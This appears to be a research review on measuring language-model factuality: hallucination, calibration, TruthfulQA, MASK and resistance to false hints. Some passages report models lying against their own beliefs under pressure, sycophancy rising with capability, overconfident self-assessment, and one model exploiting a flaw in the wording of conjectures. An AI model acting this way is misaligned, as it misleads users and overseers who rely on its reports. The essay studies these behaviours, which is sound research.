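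The hallucination rate is easy to misread on its own. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard from September 2026 gives the lowest rate on the older version of the test, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. A model that small can recall few specialist facts, so it must have declined nearly every question. The rate also rises when a model answers more questions correctly but makes the same number of mistakes. A model with 5 wrong answers and 50 right ones out of 100 has a rate of 10%. With 5 wrong and 90 right, the rate is 50%, although the second model is the better source.

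The net score avoids that problem, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. In practice, even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

Scores can be compared over time only within one version of the test. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. On the original version, the best net score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 44 in September 2026. Much of that gain came from recall. Claude 4.1 Opus, the 2025 leader, answered 36% of the questions correctly, which implies that it got 31% wrong. Fable 5.1, with a net score of 43 on the same version, answered 67% correctly, which implies that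 it got 24% wrong. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.1, the share of questions declined or answered in part fell from 33% to 9%, and the hallucination rate rose from about 49% to 73%.

The scores probably don't reflect memorized answers. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private, and across 86 models the average difference between net scores on the two sets was only 0.2 points.

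### Larger models do not always decline more wisely

An older test, SimpleQA, allows a closer comparison of small and large models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a set of 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The table shows the paper's results for the smallest and largest models in two families, as percentages of all questions. The last column is the hallucination rate, calculated with Artificial Analysis' formula.

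| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 98 |

Opus declined about 36 fewer questions per 100 than Haiku. Roughly 18 of those additional answers were right and 17 were wrong. In the GPT-4o family, the larger model answered more than four times as many questions correctly, but neither model declined more than 1% of the questions. In both families, the larger model had better recall but was no more cautious. Caution differed much more between the two companies' models than between sizes, which suggests that it comes from how the companies train their models to respond.

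### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the grading of ordinary benchmarks, where a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", so even an unlikely guess is worth making. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *w* points. A guess with probability *q* of being right then earns *q* − *w*(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only if *q* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, so a guess is worthwhile only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 9, which Wei and colleagues mention, would raise that threshold to 90%. None of the eight models they tested got 90% of its attempted answers right.

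Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards are scored. They argue that adding more hallucination tests would not be enough, since developers would still train for the other benchmarks. Artificial Analysis has partly made this change. Its general capability index now gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination.

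The explanation fits the AA-Omniscience results, in which leading models keep guessing even though the prompt tells them not to. A habit learned over long training could well survive a single instruction. But benchmarks aren't the only source of the habit, because human raters also favor confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how developers train a reward model to predict those ratings and then train the language model to score well with it. This training would still favor confident answers even if benchmarks were scored differently.

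The incentive to guess also does not easily explain the differences between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same leaderboards in 2024, yet GPT-4o declined 1% of SimpleQA questions and Claude 3 Opus declined 40%. In 2026 the hallucination rates of two leading models were 4% and about 69%. The incentive is real, but developers clearly have a lot of freedom in how they respond to it.

A more basic problem is that a penalty can change how often a model answers without improving its sense of which answers are right. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly but can't tell which 60, so its best estimate of being right is 60% on every question. It should answer every question under a penalty of 1 and decline every question under a penalty of 9. Something like this may explain Claude Sonnet 4's many refusals on Li's recall quiz. A count of refusals alone may not distinguish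 greater caution from better judgment.

### Calibration and ranking

Asking for a probability removes the decision about whether to answer. Researchers then usually report the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into bands by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. In each band they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

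ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |average confidence in band *b* − share right in band *b*|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in band *b* and *n* is the total. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model D states 60% confidence every time, so its ECE is 0, but its confidence doesn't help identify the four mistakes. Model E states 95% for each right answer and 90% for each wrong one. Its average confidence is 93% and its accuracy is 60%, so with one band from 90% to 100% its ECE is 0.33, even though its mistakes can all be identified by their lower confidence.

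E ranks its answers well. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. E scores 1 and D scores 0.5, the same as chance. This difference matters in practice because someone with a record of E's past answers could correct its confidence by reading 95% as "right" and 90% as "wrong", but no correction of that kind would help D. D does better on the Brier score, however, with 0.24 against 0.33, because that score heavily penalizes E's confident mistakes.

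The ECE also depends on the choice of bands. Splitting the top band at 95% raises E's ECE from 0.33 to 0.39, so figures from studies with different bands are not directly comparable.

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the point about model D in general terms in *ProbabilityBench*. A forecaster who always reports the overall frequency of an event is calibrated, however little they know about individual cases. Ordinary calibration tests also can't show whether any single probability was right, because each event happens or fails to happen only once. The researchers therefore simulate events by fixed rules and show a model only some of the facts, so they can compare its probability in each case with the true one. In one case, a memo describes a theoretical paper with modest novelty and a sound argument, and the exact chance that reviewers accept it, given what the memo reveals, is 86%.

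### What size improves and what post-training decides

The standard finding that calibration improves with size comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested four Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, alike in design and trained on the same amount of text. They gave each model questions with lettered options and measured its confidence in each option as the probability it gave to that letter as the next token, rather than asking it to state its confidence. In almost all cases the larger models were better calibrated, and adding a few sample questions to the prompt also improved calibration.

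The result depended on wording. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Across the tasks in one large collection, they also found that models were not noticeably better calibrated on the tasks where they were more accurate. Larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated, but their better calibration did not seem to come from knowing more about a subject. That fits the weak correlation between calibration and general capability that *Safetywashing* reports.

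Kadavath and colleagues then had each model answer a question and, in a new prompt, asked it whether the proposed answer was true. When the 52-billion-parameter model gave an answer more than a 50% chance of being true, that answer was right much more often than its answers in general, and this gap grew with model size. Small models' answers were also easier for models of every size to judge than large models' answers, presumably because large models make more plausible mistakes. So larger models were better at self-evaluation even though their own answers were harder to judge.

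All of these were base models. When Kadavath and colleagues tested models that had also been post-trained on human preferences, calibration looked very poor, with far too much probability on the favored option. The problem was mostly that the models' scores for the options were too far apart. A model converts its scores for candidate tokens into probabilities, and dividing every score by a number above 1, called the temperature, makes the probabilities less extreme. If two options differ by 5 in score, the favorite gets 99.3%. A temperature of 2.5 shrinks the difference to 2, and the favorite gets 88%. That same temperature largely repaired calibration on three different tests, so post-training had exaggerated the models' confidence but preserved most of the information about which answers were doubtful. This was a quick experiment, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training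 might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

Users today mostly see the confidence a model states in words or numbers. When Wei and colleagues asked for a percentage alongside each SimpleQA answer, models were more often right when they stated higher confidence. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview was better than o1-mini, but all four consistently overstated their confidence. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and compared how often a model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. By this measure o1-preview was close to calibrated, so how consistently it answered was a better guide to its reliability than the percentages it stated.

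SimpleQA probably exaggerates models' overconfidence because of how its questions were selected. It includes a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on 100 questions and gets 80 right. If those 80 are removed, the model has stated 80% confidence on the remaining 20 and got them all wrong. SimpleQA's filter was milder than that, but selecting questions that models fail tends to make models look overconfident. AA-Omniscience has the same bias, since Artificial Analysis also screens its questions against leading models.

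A more recent test avoids that filter. For *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions without help from AI and gave them to 15 models. Fifty questions test spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Fifty require careful arithmetic. Fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The last fifty are practically unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Models chose one of four options and gave a probability from 0 to 100%.

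The main measure was the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. In each generation, the larger model of a family beat the smaller one. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high, so more reasoning helped only up to the standard setting. Newer models weren't reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, behind Google's models from the previous generation. But it is a small model, so this is weak evidence that calibration in general is getting worse.

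The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so the gains with size and effort may come partly from more right answers. In the study, a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same Brier score but got 82.7% right. If each had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer's sense of which answers were doubtful therefore lowered the score by about 0.10, and Gemini's lowered it by 0.04. This is only one person on 200 questions, but it suggests that Gemini was worse than the volunteer at judging which of its answers were doubtful and made up for it by getting more right. Refusals also make it harder to compare companies, because ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored a refusal as a random guess at 25%,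 and OpenAI's models and the older Gemini models often refused to quote copyrighted books.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, examined how a kind of distillation used in post-training can make a model's stated confidence less reliable. One copy of the model acts as teacher and sees extra information, such as the correct solution. The student copy sees only the question and learns to imitate the teacher's output. If that output includes a confidence statement, the student learns to sound as sure as the teacher without having the same information.

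They report that distillation makes overconfidence worse, but their results are more mixed. On science questions, distillation raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 31% to 49%, and its average confidence from 90% to 97%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 59 points to 48. It shrank in all eight comparisons they list, because accuracy rose by more than confidence. In some cases, distillation more clearly harmed the model's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones by confidence. On tasks that require software tools, the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.40 to 0.09, as the model came to state near-certainty almost every time. Ranking got worse in two of the four combinations of model and task, and better in the other two.

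Model size made little difference to stated confidence after distillation. Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters all stated an average confidence close to 100%. Zhang and colleagues largely fixed this by changing the training data. They had the student attempt each question several times and replaced the confidence in the training example with the share of attempts that succeeded. On the tool-use tasks, Qwen3-8B then stated an average confidence of 69.9% and answered 70.6% correctly, a slightly higher accuracy than under ordinary distillation. Its expected calibration error (ECE) only fell from 0.32 to 0.23, because it was still overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

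Together, these experiments suggest that larger models contain better information about which of their answers are reliable. Whether users can see this information depends heavily on post-training, which can teach a model to report it or to sound equally certain of every answer. Developers can evidently make a model's stated confidence more accurate without making the model larger or more capable.

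### Predicting one's own skill

Judging an answer it has already written is easier for a model than predicting whether it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues tested prediction by having each model try trivia questions 30 times each, then training it, with an added output, to predict its success rate from the question alone. The largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. On other kinds of task, the figure was 0.93 for arithmetic, 0.69 for writing short programs, 0.62 for school mathematics problems and 0.61 for guessing the last word of a passage. Larger models transferred this skill to new tasks better, but the predicted probabilities on those tasks were often badly calibrated, and mostly too low.

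The models had surely learned, in part, how hard a question is for anyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so each had learned something specific to its own abilities, but not a great deal.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked finished commercial models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested was overconfident. Most could rank tasks by likelihood of success better than chance, but neither calibration nor ranking improved with general capability in the Llama and GPT families. Both improved in the Claude family, although most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than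 several Llama and GPT models. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that models could not solve a task before predicting whether they would. This may have held back the newest models.

In a second experiment, each model received nine offers of paid programming work in a row. It earned $1 for a success, lost $1 for a failure and could decline any offer. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, so a model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn about 50 cents per offer on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too much work and made almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious in general but no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their own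 stated probabilities, so the losses came from overestimating their chances of success.

Working through a longer task often didn't help either. The researchers gave ten models 499 software repair tasks and asked for a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

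Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. The model gave a probability for each and then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems because eight had already been solved, three had no clear true-or-false form, and the model had answered the other two only by exploiting a condition missing from the wording. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, and a computer checked the proofs.

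| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

Weighting the gap in each row by its number of problems gives an ECE of 0.513. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved 9 of the 87 problems (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. Its ranking of the problems was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the probabilities to decide which problems to start with, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

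With only nine successes, the AUROC is imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.52 to 0.91, and even this is too narrow, because five of the nine solutions came from two groups of closely linked problems. The design also makes the model look more overconfident, because it chose problems that it rated highly, and these will include many that it overestimated. Even if a model overestimates and underestimates equally often, its list will include problems it wrongly rates at 60% and leave out those it wrongly rates at 20%. This can't easily explain a gap of 50 points, but the gap would probably have been smaller if someone else had chosen the problems. Khaitan and colleagues acknowledge that they observed nothing below 50% and that they tested only one model.

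There is some evidence that models are less well calibrated about their own skills than about the facts they know. Errors of 50 points are far larger than any the best models showed in *Confidence Bench*. Calibration on factual questions also improves with model size, but calibration about skills did not in two of the three families that Barkan and colleagues tested. The evidence for a similar gap in ranking is weak. Barkan and colleagues note that an earlier study of trivia questions found AUROC values similar to theirs for programming.

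The factual tests mostly measure confidence after a model answers, while the skill tests measure it before an attempt, but difficulty matters even more. In *Confidence Bench*, nearly all the models were well calibrated on arithmetic, which they could do. Stated confidence tends to stay high whether a task is easy or close to impossible, so overconfidence is greatest at the edge of what a model can do. As models become more capable, they solve tasks on which older models were badly overconfident. A fixed test can then show better calibration even if the newer models are no better at recognizing the limits of their ability.

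## Testing whether a model repeats falsehoods that people believe

A language model can give a wrong answer because it learned its training text poorly or because it learned a falsehood that is common in that text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812, when it is 152,643, because it hadn't mastered multiplication. It also answered that someone who smashes a mirror will have seven years of bad luck, a superstition common in its training data. Errors of this second kind are called imitative falsehoods. Larger models predict text better, so Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, expected them to make fewer arithmetic mistakes but repeat more misconceptions. They called this increase in errors with model size inverse scaling, and researchers later ran a contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find more examples.

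### How TruthfulQA works

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law, conspiracy theories and proverbs. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that they thought some people would answer falsely. They tested the first batch several times on the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model. One question in the set is whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. GPT-3 falsely answered that it can help.

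The model replies in a full sentence, and a human rater separately judges whether the reply is true and whether it is informative. Claims must be literally true, so a claim that is true only within astrology counts as false. A reply counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so a model could score 100% for truth by answering "I have no comment" every time. A volunteer with internet access gave true answers 94% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 87% of the time.

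The table shows results for the smallest and largest models in three families. The figures are percentages of all questions, except in the last column, which shows the percentage of informative answers that were true.

| Model | True | Informative | Both | True share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 | 20 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 19 |
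| GPT-Neo/J, 125 million | 43.6 | 54.3 | 10.3 | 19 |
| GPT-Neo/J, 6 billion | 26.8 | 90.0 | 18.2 | 20 |
| GPT-2, 117 million | 35.4 | 68.8 | 12.4 | 18 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 29.3 | 89.8 | 20.8 | 23 |

In every family, the larger model gave fewer true answers, and Lin and colleagues concluded that larger models are less truthful. But the last column hardly changes for GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J, and it rises for GPT-2. The small models gave many vague or irrelevant replies, which count as true. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only "You smash a mirror." When small models said something relevant, they were wrong about as often as the large ones. Much of the decline therefore came from larger models giving false answers where smaller ones gave useless ones. That is worse for a user who believes the answers, but it is weak evidence that the larger models had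 a less accurate picture of the world.

A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the largest GPT-3 model's share of true answers from 20% to 58%, but its share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

In a multiple-choice version, where models could not score by being vague, Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to true and false reference answers. The larger models still did worse, and no model did significantly better than guessing. So larger models did lean more toward popular falsehoods, even if the headline figures exaggerate how much less truthful they were.

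### How the choice of questions affected the result

A model might fail a trick question because of its odd wording rather than because of a misconception. To check this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to remove the misconception. GPT-3 wrongly said that fortune cookies come from China but correctly said that chocolate chip cookies come from the United States. Larger models did better on the edited questions in every model family, so the wording was not the main problem.

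Filtering the questions based on GPT-3's failures had a larger effect. Suppose two models each get 40% of a large pool of questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. If someone keeps only the questions the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 60%, although they are equally good. TruthfulQA's filter was milder, but it skewed scores in the same direction.

The unfiltered questions give a fairer comparison. On those, the average truth score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 model, 0.316 and 0.258 for the next two, and 0.284 for the largest. The largest model comes last on the full set only because the filter kept questions that it had failed. It still scored lower than the smallest model on the unfiltered questions, and so did the largest GPT-Neo/J model, with the score falling from 0.384 to 0.287 even though GPT-Neo/J was not used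 in the filtering. The filter also means that a later model can beat GPT-3 on the full set without being more truthful in general.

Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, found that the effect of size depends on the method used to choose the model's answer. The usual method picks the listed answer to which the model gives the highest probability after the question. But some answers are probable after almost any question. Suppose a model is asked which Dutch city is the seat of government, and gives Amsterdam a probability of 30% and The Hague 20%. After a question mark alone, it gives Amsterdam 10% and The Hague 1%. The question makes Amsterdam 3 times as probable and The Hague 20 times as probable, so Goel's method picks The Hague.

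As GPT-2 grew from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the accuracy of its most probable answers on TruthfulQA fell from 42% to 36%. The accuracy of the "surprisingly likely" answers, which Goel's method selects, stayed about the same, at 51% and 52%. For Meta's 2023 LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the most probable answers were correct 34%, 43% and 37% of the time, compared with 58%, 59% and 58% for Goel's method. These base models evidently contained information that favored the true answers even when a popular falsehood was the most probable reply.

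The wording of the answers may account for some of this gain. Goel noticed that giving even more weight to rare answers, to the point of nearly ignoring the question, seemed to raise the TruthfulQA score further. That would only happen if the benchmark's true answers tend to be less common phrases. But the method also improved LLaMA-2's choice of endings for short stories, so its gains don't come only from a quirk of TruthfulQA.

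### What later scores mean

Post-training soon reversed the trend. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report results for newer models, including an early Anthropic assistant trained to behave as if it had been given a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Among the largest versions of this assistant, scores on the multiple-choice questions rose with size. Without that training step, the same models got worse with size, as GPT-3 had. This comparison is much cleaner than most because the models differ only in the training step.

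Improvement with model size looked very slow at the time. Extending the trend for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human preferences, predicted a score of 48% for a model with 10²⁰ parameters, compared with 95% for people. Lin and colleagues correctly expected faster progress. By 2025, according to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a post by the benchmark's creators, the top scorers were often the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

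That post was a response to a flaw in the multiple-choice test. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no checks) could in principle pick the right option 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. For example, if two options mean the same thing and only one option can be right, neither is the answer. The creators now recommend a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer, which removes this kind of clue.

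Other clues remain in the 790 pairs of the new version. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) described each answer by six features, including its length and the numbers of negations and hedging words. A simple statistical model using only these features, again without the questions, separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy. Without the count of negations, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. Negations help because the true reply to a question about a myth often contains a "no" or a "not". Some of this is a legitimate feature of the subject, but it means that a model could score well above chance by habitually denying things.

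Namjoo and colleagues then removed pairs until the six features were almost useless, with 52.2% accuracy. This left 476 pairs. Fourteen open models ranked in much the same order on these as on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.915, so the clues did little to distort comparisons between those models. The clues matter more when someone treats a score of 70% or 80% as a measure of how often a model resists misconceptions.

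Current TruthfulQA scores are hard to compare because different groups report results on different versions of the test. Namjoo and colleagues note that recent models approach human performance on the paired version. Yet on one public leaderboard in May 2026, the best score was 66.9%, from Granite 3.3, a model with only 8 billion parameters. The most likely explanation is that the leaderboard mixes versions and leaves out most leading models.

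The questions have also been public since 2021, so models may have trained on them. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) describes a check that hides one answer option, has the model guess the missing text, and compares the guess with the original. A similarity above 0.4 suggests that the model has seen the test. Gemma 7B, an open Google model, exceeded that on TruthfulQA, while four other small models scored between 0.03 and 0.22. A low score makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model can learn the right answer to a question without learning to reproduce its options.

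A model that has never seen the test has probably still seen its contents, because Lin and colleagues drew on Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions, among other sources. A model that learned from that list that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis has gained real knowledge. A high score therefore shows that the model knows famous myths, but it is weaker evidence that the model avoids misconceptions nobody has catalogued.

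### Comparing truthfulness with general capability

*Safetywashing*, the 2024 study whose compute estimates appeared earlier, measured how closely scores on TruthfulQA and other safety tests track general capability. To build a capability score, Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, covering school mathematics, medical exams, common sense and other subjects, and rescaled each benchmark's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so this sum serves as a measure of general capability. It accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the scores.

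With only two benchmarks, each would have a weight of about 0.71. A model that scored 1.2 standard deviations above average on one and 0.8 on the other would have a capability score of 0.71 × 1.2 + 0.71 × 0.8, or about 1.4. In the actual study, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and Mixtral 8x22B, one of the largest open models of early 2024, scored 4.85.

Finally, the researchers ranked the same models from safest to least safe on each safety test and calculated the rank correlation between each ranking and capability. The intervals in the table come from a standard approximation for 26 models.

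| Test | Rank correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, original multiple-choice version | 0.81 | 0.61 to 0.91 |
| Calibration error on MMLU, an exam in academic subjects | 0.20 | −0.21 to 0.55 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.84 to −0.37 |

Sycophancy is the tendency to repeat the answer the user seems to prefer. A negative correlation means that more capable models did it more. The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy on the same exam, not with the capability score. The corresponding figure for the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, was 0.96.

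For comparison, the 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so TruthfulQA tracked general capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test does. Ren and colleagues conclude that TruthfulQA simply measures accuracy, and that a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The result also suggests that more capable models repeat fewer well-known misconceptions, which is some evidence that they have a more accurate picture of the world.

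But the correlation doesn't show that making a model larger or more capable would make it more truthful. Among base models, the correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability was 0.70, yet Goel found no steady improvement with size within LLaMA-2. Goel ran the largest version at reduced numerical precision, which may have lowered its score. Newer model families are more capable and are also trained on more and better data, and any of these differences could raise the score. The study also used the version of TruthfulQA that can be gamed with a decision tree, so part of the correlation may reflect capable models' skill at eliminating answer options.

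Figures for 2024 models can also go out of date quickly. The sycophancy result is the most likely to change, because developers can train models to be less sycophantic. The result also held for base models (−0.66), so post-training on human preferences was not the only cause. A model has to work out what a user prefers before it can flatter them, and larger models may be better at that.

### Separating what a model knows from what it says

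When a model answers a TruthfulQA question falsely, we can't tell whether it never learned the truth or learned it and gave the popular answer anyway. The MASK benchmark separates these cases by using neutral questions to elicit a model's belief and comparing that belief with the model's statements under pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples is built around a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%).

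The researchers ask each neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers disagree, the model counts as having no belief on the matter. If the true rate was 11.4%, a model that believes that figure but writes 4% in a press release is accurate but dishonest, while one that believes and writes 8% is honest but inaccurate.

Models trained with more compute were more accurate but less honest. Highly capable models generally got more than 70% of the facts right when asked neutrally. But in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted its own belief in 26.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models often gave evasive answers.

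Honesty may fall partly because larger models have more beliefs to contradict. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs about 40% of the propositions and contradicts half of those beliefs, while a large model has consistent beliefs about 90% and contradicts 40% of them. The small model lies in 20% of all cases and the large one in 36%, so the small model appears more honest even though it contradicts a larger share of its beliefs. Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, so this effect probably contributes, but they don't report how much.

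Training also affects how often models of the same size lie. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were trained from the same base model, but V3 lied in 53.5% of cases and R1 in 42.9%. Simply telling Llama 2 models to be honest and truthful also raised their honesty scores, by 12.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.8 points for the 13-billion-parameter model.

A model writing a press release may be following instructions or playing a part rather than lying. The researchers tried to exclude obvious fiction, and they asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied. Its answers matched the study's verdicts 83.6% of the time. This is evidence that the model could recognize the statements as false, but it doesn't settle whether "lying" is the right word. A language model made the verdicts by reading the replies, and it agreed with human labels in 86.4% of a sample of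 150. Errors at that rate could easily reverse the order of two models a few points apart, but they can't explain the gap between 27% and 63%.

In MASK, the neutral answers are the relevant evidence on whether more capable models represent the world more accurately, and they improve strongly with compute. The pressured answers show that models don't always tell the reader what they know.

### Resisting false claims in the prompt

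MASK pressures a model to say something false. Other tests insert a false claim and check whether the model adopts it. *Too Big to Fool* (Samsami, Richter and colleagues, 2024) added lines such as "(hint: the correct answer is A)", when A was wrong, to questions from nine multiple-choice benchmarks. It compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four families, including Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Because the models started at different accuracies, the paper measured each loss relative to the original accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 75% is a 6.25% drop and a fall from 60% to 55% is an 8.33% drop.

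Every model lost accuracy, but the larger model lost less in all four families. All the models scored almost perfectly when the hints were true, so the larger models weren't just ignoring the hints. The larger models were also better at following a direct instruction to choose a wrong answer, except in Google's Gemma family. Samsami and colleagues also argue that memorized test questions are an unlikely explanation. They base this on comparing a model they had deliberately overtrained on the test data with one that could not have seen it.

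They interpret the result as evidence that larger models have a more robust internal picture of the world. But knowing more answers could be enough to explain it. Suppose a model assumes that hints are right 90% of the time and that a wrong hint is equally likely to name any wrong option. If it spreads its remaining doubt evenly over the other options, it should keep its own answer when a hint contradicts it only if it was more than 90% sure beforehand. A model that knows more will be that sure more often, so it will resist more false hints even if it trusts hints just as much.

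A newer experiment partly controls for this. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 facts and stated a false version of each in 19 ways, such as a bare assertion, a rumor, an appeal to authority or a remark to a child. They then asked, for example, whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is, and counted a model as following the false claim if it said yes to London and no to Paris. For each model, they kept only facts that it answered correctly without the claim, so ignorance could not explain the errors, although a model may still be more or less certain of a fact.

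In the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models followed false claims less often. The conversational version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters followed nearly all of them. The conversational Qwen3 models followed them at a high rate at every size from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, though the largest is harder to compare by size because it is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters for any one token. Post-training also seems to matter. It usually made models less likely to follow a false claim, but the conversational version of Qwen3-8B followed them 18.1 points more often than its base model.

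The phrasing of a claim also affected the results. Across the 16 models analyzed, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", appeals to authority, formal language and child-directed language were unusually persuasive. Weakly worded claims and reports of what someone's brother believes were unusually unpersuasive. It is sensible to discount a brother's opinion, and some of the responses that Du and colleagues count as following a false claim may be sensible too. If a user says "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether it is, a model that says yes may be answering within the supposition rather than treating it as fact.

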